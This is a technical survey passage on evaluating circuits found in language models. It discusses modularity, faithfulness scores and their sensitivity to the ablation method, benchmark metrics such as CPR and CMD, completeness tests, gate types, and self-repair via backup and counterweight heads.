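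The other difficulty is that models reuse components in both purpose-built and unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for picking out the right name shares 78 per cent of its attention heads with a circuit for naming the colour of an object. Researchers usually interpret this overlap as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm, but Li and Subramani point out that the shared components may be ones that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks they studied. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

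Even removing components that belonged to only one of two circuits usually harmed other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task. Addition was an exception, as removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

When tasks are alike, a network can use almost the same parts for all of them. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) studied a small non-transformer network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a crab, a shell or an octopus. Only about 1.5 per cent of its weights distinguished between the targets, and most of those were connected to the input that specifies the target. In effect, the network used one navigation system for all three targets and a small set of weights to switch between them.

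Nothing in ordinary training discourages this kind of sharing, which is why some researchers force most of a model's weights to zero to keep circuits separate. But a shared part can still be modular. A navigation system that serves three targets may be a good module for navigation. In Llama, the same neurons add months, hours and plain numbers, so a test that compared adding months with adding hours would find no separate parts, while one that compared adding with turning the sum into the name of a month might find two.

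The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single named task can cover several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took variants of four standard tasks, including arithmetic and picking out the right name, and found a circuit for each variant in three models. It then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. Both circuits remained faithful when exchanged in only 43 of 136 pairs. A test of modularity can therefore fail either because the model has no separate parts or because the researcher divided the work differently from the model.

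## Faithfulness: how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces

A circuit can be separate from the rest of the model and still produce only part of the behaviour that researchers want to explain. To find out how much it produces, they keep the circuit, ablate everything else and compare the result with the full model. This requires a measure of the behaviour, m, such as how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. The faithfulness score is then

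f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m(empty) is the value after ablating everything, including the circuit. Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit under study. Then f = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of what ablation took away. Without the subtraction, a circuit that did nothing would score 0.5 / 4.0, or 0.125, instead of zero.

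The score can also exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that this happens when the parts outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance. If the circuit alone reached 5.4 in this example, f would be 1.4. That is a worse match than 0.8, because the circuit leaves out this suppression.

Many researchers accept a circuit once its faithfulness reaches 85 per cent. Hanna and colleagues aimed to reach that level with 1 to 2 per cent of a model's edges, and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) applies the same threshold to circuits for refusal and flattery in chat models. The 85 per cent threshold is a convention, and its meaning depends on what m measures.

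### Three measures of behaviour

The most common choice for m is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A third is answer agreement, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give the same top answer.

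These measures can rank circuits differently. Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens, and "Mary" is correct:

| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference (Mary − John) | KL divergence | Same top answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.79 | 0 | – |
| Circuit A | 6% | 1% | 93% | 1.79 | 1.27 | No |
| Circuit B | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.12 | 0.24 | Yes |

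Circuit A scores perfectly on logit difference, because "Mary" is still six times as likely as "John", but it would almost always output "the". Circuit B gives the right answer, but with almost none of the model's confidence. Logit difference suits a researcher who wants to explain only the choice between the two names. KL divergence works for any task, but it also penalises a circuit for changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

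Hanna and colleagues showed that checking how much a new circuit overlaps with one worked out by hand can't replace measuring its faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement, one automatic method found completely unfaithful circuits until it could use 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge from the token embedding to the first MLP too low, and the task requires that edge. Overlap also can't show which of two circuits covers more. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") and the circuit for naming a country's capital had an overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories.

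### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers have tried most of these measures on the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences like "After Mary and John had lunch, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, but its average probability for the right name was only 49 per cent.

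The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends to a later component with its value from a similar sentence with three different names, and looked for heads whose replacement changed the logit difference. They then studied where those heads attend and what they copy. The 26 heads fall into seven groups:

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
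| Previous-token heads | Word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" from the word before |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Use that copy to supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Last word | Collect the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Last word | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Last word | Attend to names and lower their scores |
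| Backup name movers | Last word | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then wrongly scored "John" above "Mary" in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but the circuit predicted the direction of the effect.

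To measure faithfulness, they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the 26-head circuit with averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87 per cent of the original 3.56. They didn't subtract a value for the empty circuit, so this isn't quite the f defined above. They also left every MLP in place, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87 per cent is therefore the performance of the 26 heads together with all of the model's MLPs.

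A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored within 0.1 of the full model, or 97 per cent of the full model's score. Because a circuit can score this high while leaving out heads that matter, Wang and colleagues added completeness tests.

The circuit does even better when measured by how often its answer matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an edge version of it under resampling and found 99 per cent agreement. The two results are compatible, since a circuit can give the right name a smaller lead than the model does and still rank it first.

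### Comparing circuits of different sizes

A circuit with 5 per cent of the edges should be more faithful than one with 1 per cent, so a single score can't show which discovery method is better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. They then plot f against k, the share of edges in the circuit, and calculate two areas:

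CPR = ∫ f(k) dk
CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. A method whose circuits have f = 1 at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A method whose circuits have f = 1.5 for half the range and 0.5 for the other half also has a CPR of 1, but its CMD is 0.5. CPR is for finding parts that help the model answer correctly, while CMD is for finding everything that affects the answer, including parts that make the model perform worse.

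The benchmark covers four tasks (picking out the name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four language models. It ablates edges by resampling from a fixed partner for each input. Random circuits had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. Hanna and colleagues' method, the best overall, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and had a CMD of 0.00 to 0.22. The exact method, which ablates edges one by one, reached 0.02 for the name task in GPT-2 small but only 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, which may poorly predict what happens when many edges are missing together.

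*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This gave a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 on the name task in all four models, about as good as the best existing methods. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B the CMD was 0.45, worse than the best baseline's 0.09. A second team averaged the scores of several methods and got the highest CPR for the name task in GPT-2 small, 2.43, up from 2.30. A third team scored whole paths instead of edges and got a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

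A CPR of 2.43 is odd for a measure of faithfulness, because it means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, had more than twice the full model's logit difference. The same entry had a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different selections of edges, because a curve that averages 2.43 is at least 1.43 away from 1 on average. Neither score can therefore be used to judge the circuits behind the other.

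Overshoot also complicates the current record, set by *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which reports CPR scores 46 to 343 per cent above the runner-up's across the benchmark's combinations of model and task. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found that most of Matryoshka's lead over their own method came from overshoot. Over twelve combinations, the released Matryoshka circuits had an average CMD of 0.92, compared with 0.24 for those from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method. By that measure, the Matryoshka circuits were further from the model than the original benchmark's random circuits, although the random circuits were made of edges rather than whole components.

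Both areas also give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person might be able to read. Circuits with up to 2 per cent of the edges account for about 2 per cent of the area, while those with more than half the edges account for 50 per cent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose averaging over a logarithmic scale of sizes instead, and capping f at 1. For subject–verb agreement in one model, they compared a ranking of components that recovered the behaviour with very small circuits and another that recovered nothing until about 1 per cent of the components and then overshot:

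| | Early recovery | Late recovery with overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 0.94 | **1.01** |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.06 | **0.05** |
| Logarithmic average (higher is better) | **0.76** | 0.59 |

The early ranking is more useful to someone looking for a small circuit, but it ranks second on both of the benchmark's measures. Capping f at 1 also has a drawback, because a circuit that far exceeds the model then gets the same score as one that matches it.

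### Comparing circuits with random ones

A score of 0.8 would mean little if most circuits of that size scored 0.8. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit scored higher than all 100 of its random sets. This test is easy to pass because a small random set of edges rarely forms an unbroken path from the input to the output.

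*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) made the comparison with random circuits harder by building them from complete paths and letting them be larger than the circuit under test. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of the random ones. The circuits for indirect objects and for Greater-Than, the task of giving a war an end year later than its start, both passed even when the random circuits had 90 per cent as many edges as the whole model. Most random circuits of that size lack at least one edge that the task needs, so a well-chosen small circuit can be more faithful.

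Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- In the independence test, the model's performance with the circuit removed should tell us nothing about how well the full model does on the same input.
- In the minimality test, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers have added at random.

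| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs are a useful check on the tests, because their circuits are known exactly, and those circuits passed. All four circuits from trained models did far better than chance but failed the equivalence test, so none of them fully matched its model's behaviour. In GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

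Strangely, for both GPT-2 circuits, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values came from another input. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this problem directly. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and changed only how they tested it:

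- Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores.
- Resampling gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads.
- Scores fell when a head in the circuit could act at every word and not just at the position given in the circuit's description.
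- Scores rose when the averages used for ablation came from more sentences.

The procedure closest to Wang and colleagues' actual hypothesis uses edges and specific positions. It gave a median faithfulness score well above 100 per cent, compared with the published 87 per cent. Some other combinations gave scores below zero.

The score also depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first gives extreme values when the full model barely favours one name, and Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of per cent on some sentences. The scores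 for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that recovers 87 per cent on average may therefore match the model poorly on many individual sentences.

Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". Its weights were compiled from a program, so the mechanism is known. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces the edge's value with its value from another input, which is identical, so the edge looks unnecessary. But zero ablation removes the position information and the model fails, so the edge looks essential.

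Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods on this model. The methods used resampling, but the answer key listed the edges that zero ablation would require, and all three appeared to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to list the edges required under resampling instead, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

In GPT-2, mean ablation keeps the information that a name is coming, so it tests only how the circuit picks the name. Zero ablation also tests how the circuit predicts that a name is coming. A faithfulness score therefore has to be reported with the type of ablation used.

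### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng and colleagues argue that a ranking of circuits can be wrong even when researchers choose the ablation that fits their claim. Ablating the rest of the model changes the circuit's inputs, so the circuit may behave differently than in the intact model, an effect they call context distortion. A circuit might score well because it works well with the replacement values rather than because it does what the model does.

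To look for such errors, they compared pairs of circuits of exactly the same size in two ways:

1. On 100 prompts they measured faithfulness by KL divergence, under resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.
2. On 100 other prompts they measured answer agreement with the full model, always under resampling. Agreement counts the model's mistakes too, so the circuit has to make the same ones. For Greater-Than they checked instead whether the predicted year was later than the starting year.

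A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has lower agreement. The circuits came from four published analyses of pretrained language models and from ten small models whose mechanisms researchers had specified in advance.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made variants of each known circuit by swapping some of its components for others from outside it. They swapped anything from a single component to three quarters of the circuit. No discovery method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. These are the shares of misranked pairs among the variants:

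| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the Greater-Than task, choosing between circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation would have been no better than choosing at random. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit's accuracy was 25.5 percentage points lower on average than the other's. On the indirect-object task, however, mean ablation caused more errors than zero ablation.

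In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran four automatic discovery methods 30 times on each task and cut the resulting circuits to the size of the published one. Under resampling, the worse circuit had higher faithfulness in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs on the four language-model tasks, depending on the method. Changing the faithfulness measure made little difference. With all four methods pooled, the rate was 18.0 per cent for KL divergence, 16.4 per cent for logit difference and 17.6 per cent for probability difference.

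These rates sound worse than they are, because in the misranked pairs the chosen circuit's agreement was lower by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Each prompt was run with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point corresponds to three answers out of 300. Some of the misrankings are probably noise between nearly equal circuits. Such pairs are common because discovery methods tend to return circuits of similar quality, which may be why the rates are higher than in the first experiment.

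In a third experiment, Geng and colleagues tested the explanation on 100 misranked pairs in which the gap in agreement was at least half a point and the error also appeared on new prompts. They kept both circuits fixed but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice of connections to restore gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. These included 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

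This is good evidence that the altered context contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that it explains all of them. The search tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, and a comparison between two circuits has only two possible outcomes, so some restorations could succeed by luck. Testing on new prompts reduces this problem but may not remove it. Geng and colleagues also note that a restored signal can give a circuit information it would not have computed itself, so restoration can diagnose a bad ranking but can't replace the faithfulness score.

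The study's main limit is that it judges which circuit is better by agreement, which is itself measured under resampling. When a ranking under zero ablation contradicts agreement, the two ablations are giving different results, and Miller and colleagues had already shown that they can test different things. The jump from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent on Greater-Than therefore doesn't prove that zero ablation is wrong and resampling right. The errors under resampling avoid this objection, but they come from comparing KL divergence with answer agreement, and these measures can legitimately differ, as they did more sharply for circuits A and B. High agreement also doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism, because the circuit can reach the same answers in another way.

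Some published circuits also score poorly by this standard. The circuit for Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34 per cent of answers, and circuits from several automatic methods did better. Heimersheim and Janiak, who found that circuit in 2023, had tested it in the opposite direction, by running the model on an altered input and restoring the circuit's original values. Their procedure lets information from the original input pass through connections outside the circuit, whereas resampling the rest of the model blocks this.

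The ten models with specified mechanisms provide a partly independent check. Their known circuits agreed with the full models on 97 to 100 per cent of answers, so in these models the correct circuit scores well by this standard. When Geng and colleagues compared the known circuits with altered versions, faithfulness under resampling misranked between 0 and 9.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, and the resulting average loss was always below half a point. Under zero ablation, it misranked up to 77 per cent. For these small models at least, resampling is the safer way to tell a correct circuit from a damaged one. A small difference in faithfulness between two similar circuits is weak evidence under any of the three ablations.

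## Completeness: what a circuit can miss and still pass

Suppose a model has two separate routes to the same answer, and either one is enough. A circuit that contains only the first route gets a perfect faithfulness score for reproducing the behaviour, even though it omits the second. To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues introduced completeness, the requirement that a circuit contain everything the model uses for the behaviour. Researchers test for completeness in two main ways, and a circuit can pass one test and fail the other.

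### Two tests

Wang and colleagues compare the circuit and the model after the same damage. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F the average performance (such as the logit difference) of whatever parts remain active. The researcher picks a subset K of the circuit, removes it from both, and calculates

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The circuit is complete if this number is small for every K. In the example with two routes, let C and K both be the first route. Removing K leaves the circuit empty, but the model still answers correctly by the second route. The large gap shows that the circuit is incomplete.

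The other test removes the whole circuit from the model and checks that the behaviour collapses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test because nobody can try every K, and a small sample may miss the ones that show the circuit is incomplete.

A circuit that passes the first test for every K also passes the second, the removal test. When K is the whole circuit, the formula compares an empty circuit with the model minus the circuit, so a small gap means that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. When K is empty, the formula measures faithfulness, which the removal test does not check. For example, if a behaviour needs two parts together, removing either one destroys it, so a circuit with only one of them passes the removal test without being faithful.

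The removal test is easy to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the circuit cut the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44 per cent in the other six. But *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuits behind answers to single prompts, reports that the rest of the model did uniformly badly whether the removed circuit was good or poor. Poor performance after removal is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found the right parts.

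### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways: at random, by taking a whole group of heads, and by a search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The subsets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain them.

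They ran the same tests on the simpler circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative heads. When they removed the same random subsets or whole groups of heads from the model and this circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was missing parts the model uses. The deliberate search found similarly large gaps in performance between the model and each of the two circuits. The larger circuit therefore better describes how the model responds to random or whole-group removals, but it is still incomplete.

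Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all the name movers at once to check that they had found every copy, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads were now writing the name to the output, and they labelled the eight strongest as backups. Before the removal, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

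*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this more closely. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

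Gong and colleagues also proved that some backups cannot be found by scoring each head separately in the intact model. Neither a fully dormant backup nor an irrelevant head has any effect there, so they get the same score. Their method first removes the known heads, then ranks the others by how much their effects have grown. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

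They then took a circuit without backups, added the eight top-ranked heads, and tested it with the name movers as K. Incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24, below the 0.30 of Wang and colleagues' own circuit. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. The method's success is less clear across twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, where its ranking agreed with directly measured compensation at an average of only 0.12 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

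### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues trace incompleteness to the way components combine their inputs. They sort the combinations into three kinds of gate:

- An AND gate is active only if all its inputs are present.
- An OR gate is active if at least one input is present.
- An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so each one makes its own contribution.

Their toy graph has six edges:

B1 = A1 AND A2
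B2 = A3 OR A4
C = B1 + B2

Only C is connected to the output. If every A equals 1, then B1 and B2 also equal 1, and C equals 2.

The smallest faithful circuit drops one edge of the OR gate, either A3→B2 or A4→B2. The smallest complete circuit, judged by the removal test, drops one edge of the AND gate, either A1→B1 or A2→B1. The table shows why, with the two edges into C left in place throughout:

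| Lower edges in the circuit | C with only these edges | C after removing these edges from the model |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0 |
| All except A4→B2 | 2 | 1 |
| All except A2→B1 | 1 | 0 |

The second circuit matches the model's output, but A4 can still activate B2 after the circuit is removed. Removing the third circuit disables both gates because A2 alone can't activate B1. For the same reason, the third circuit produces only half of the model's output by itself. Both circuits fail Wang and colleagues' test. If K is A3→B2, removing it lowers the second circuit's output to 1 while the model's stays at 2. The third circuit fails even when K is empty.

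By the same reasoning, the smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit both need every ADDER edge. The faithful circuit also needs every AND edge and one edge from each OR gate, while the complete circuit needs every OR edge and one edge from each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues derive this rule for one gate at a time, as if each gate fed the output directly. In the whole graph, removing only B1→C and B2→C brings C to zero, so those two edges would pass the removal test without any of the lower edges. Any bottleneck would also pass, which may be one reason poor circuits do so well on this test.

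### Noising and denoising

A method that looks for a small faithful circuit has good reason to discard redundant OR edges. The usual way of testing edges also makes them hard to see. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two interventions, which both use a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs in some important detail:

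- In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts a value from the corrupted one. If the behaviour breaks, the replaced part was necessary.
- In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and inserts a value from the clean one. If the behaviour returns, the restored part was sufficient.

Suppose that every A in the toy graph is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Changing a single edge then has these effects:

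| Edge changed | C after noising (2 before) | C after denoising (0 before) |
|---|---|---|
| A1→B1 or A2→B1 (AND) | 1 | 0 |
| A3→B2 or A4→B2 (OR) | 2 | 1 |
| B1→C or B2→C (ADDER) | 1 | 1 |

Noising therefore recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates. Most discovery methods use noising, and how much of an OR gate they find depends on how they search. A method that removes edges one by one and never restores them keeps only the OR edge it tests last. A trained mask also keeps only one, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. A gradient method finds neither, because it estimates each edge's effect while all the others are in place.

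Denoising can also miss components that act earlier than the one it restores. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" forward, and a neuron recognises the pair. Restoring the neuron's clean value recovers the answer even when the head isn't restored, because that value already includes the head's contribution.

Chen and colleagues run both interventions and compare the resulting circuits. They classify edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size, or the comparison misclassifies some ADDER edges.

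Tests of the combined method used GPT-2 small on indirect objects, Greater-Than, and a grammar task with sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves". The tests compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model noticeably more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete by this test. The gain was largest for the gradient method, as expected from the analysis.

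The combined circuits also varied less between runs. The researchers repeated each search 30 times and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For indirect objects, with circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs found by noising alone differed on more edges than combined pairs did: about 90 more with trained masks, 22 more with one-by-one removal and 5 more with gradients. Faithfulness improved with the gradient method but hardly changed with the other two. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes the practical advantage of a complete circuit hard to demonstrate.

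The proportions of the gates depended heavily on the search method. One-by-one removal found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. The gradient and mask methods found far fewer OR edges, and the masks also found few AND edges. These proportions are therefore weak evidence of how common each gate is in GPT-2.

In the indirect-object circuit, OR gates mostly combine heads from the same group, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly combine heads from different groups. For example, an induction head needs input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. This fits the idea that OR gates join interchangeable copies and AND gates join different steps of one procedure.

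### Self-repair

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. To measure it, researchers compare a head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the answer's logit, with the drop in that logit when they ablate the head and let the rest of the model respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the formula

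self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who used ablation alone would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half of what it adds in the intact model.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this on a large scale in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

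Wang and colleagues suggested that models develop backup components because dropout randomly disables parts of them during training. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They suggest that training itself may sometimes break components, which would favor robustness in the same way, but they call this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. When they ablated the same head, there was almost no compensation on some tokens, while on others the correct answer's logit ended up higher than before.

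They attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to the layer norm. Ablating a head that agrees with the other components makes the residual stream smaller, so the layer norm amplifies what remains. If the amplification is 2 per cent and the original logit was 15, the logit regains 0.3. No backup component is involved, so adding more heads to the circuit would not capture this repair. But the backups in GPT-2 are not just an effect of the layer norm. When Gong and colleagues held the layer norm's scaling fixed, their method identified the documented backups even more reliably.

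Ablation can miss parts of a mechanism for reasons other than redundancy. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that if A affects B and B affects the output, changing A may still leave the output unchanged. Researchers who rank components by their effect on the output can therefore miss the early steps. For example, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model, contained a feature for "the next item" with no inputs. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final prediction, the results showed a chain from features for particular numbers, through sequences of numbers, to increasing sequences.

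### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

A complete circuit may not need to include backup heads. If a head does nothing until another one fails, someone could reasonably leave it out of an account of the intact model. In their post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván call including backups a design decision with arguments on both sides.

The answer depends partly on whether backups are dormant. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes self-repair in the indirect-object task to two mechanisms. Backup heads attend more to the right name once the name movers are ablated. Negative heads, which lower the scores of names the model is about to predict, then have less to suppress. These negative heads were already active before the ablation, counteracting the name movers.

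Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this second mechanism. Instead of deleting a component, they vary the strength λ of its signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measure how much a later component contributes:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes less when the signal is strong and more when it is weak. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Its contribution follows a straight line throughout, unlike that of a backup that switched on after a failure, which would stay flat and then rise suddenly.

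They tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the values halfway between them with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

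If this is right, those seven heads respond to the name movers in the intact model and belong in its circuit. Gong and colleagues' measurements partly support this, since the backups together contributed 0.57 before anything was removed. But three of the ten heads did not fit the formula, and most of the other evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. In that task, the researchers studied only components whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so counterweights may be more or less common in the rest of the model.

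### Circuits that defeat the definitions

Niels and Iván show that Wang and colleagues' formulas can give strange results even in a model with three nodes. Node A performs the task perfectly. The other two nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. With zero ablation, the scores are:

| Circuit | Performance | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No |
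| A | 1 | Yes |

The circuit with A and +1 is incomplete, because it already fails when K is empty. Removing +1 is one way to make it complete. An "incomplete" circuit can therefore have too many parts instead of too few, and the score doesn't show which.

The full model is also minimal by Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires that removing each node should matter, at least after some other set of nodes has been removed. Removing either constant node alone ruins the output. The full model is thus faithful, complete and minimal, but so is the smaller circuit that contains only A. Checking groups of nodes would solve this, since removing −1 and +1 together changes nothing. Minimality also depends on how the model is divided into nodes. If the two constants form a single node, the full model is no longer minimal.

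This example depends on zero ablation. Under the mean ablation that Wang and colleagues used, each removed constant would keep its value and the pair would still cancel. But mean ablation has the same problem if the two nodes output x and −x, where x varies between inputs, because the average of one can't cancel the current value of the other. Real models contain components that oppose each other, including name movers and negative name movers.

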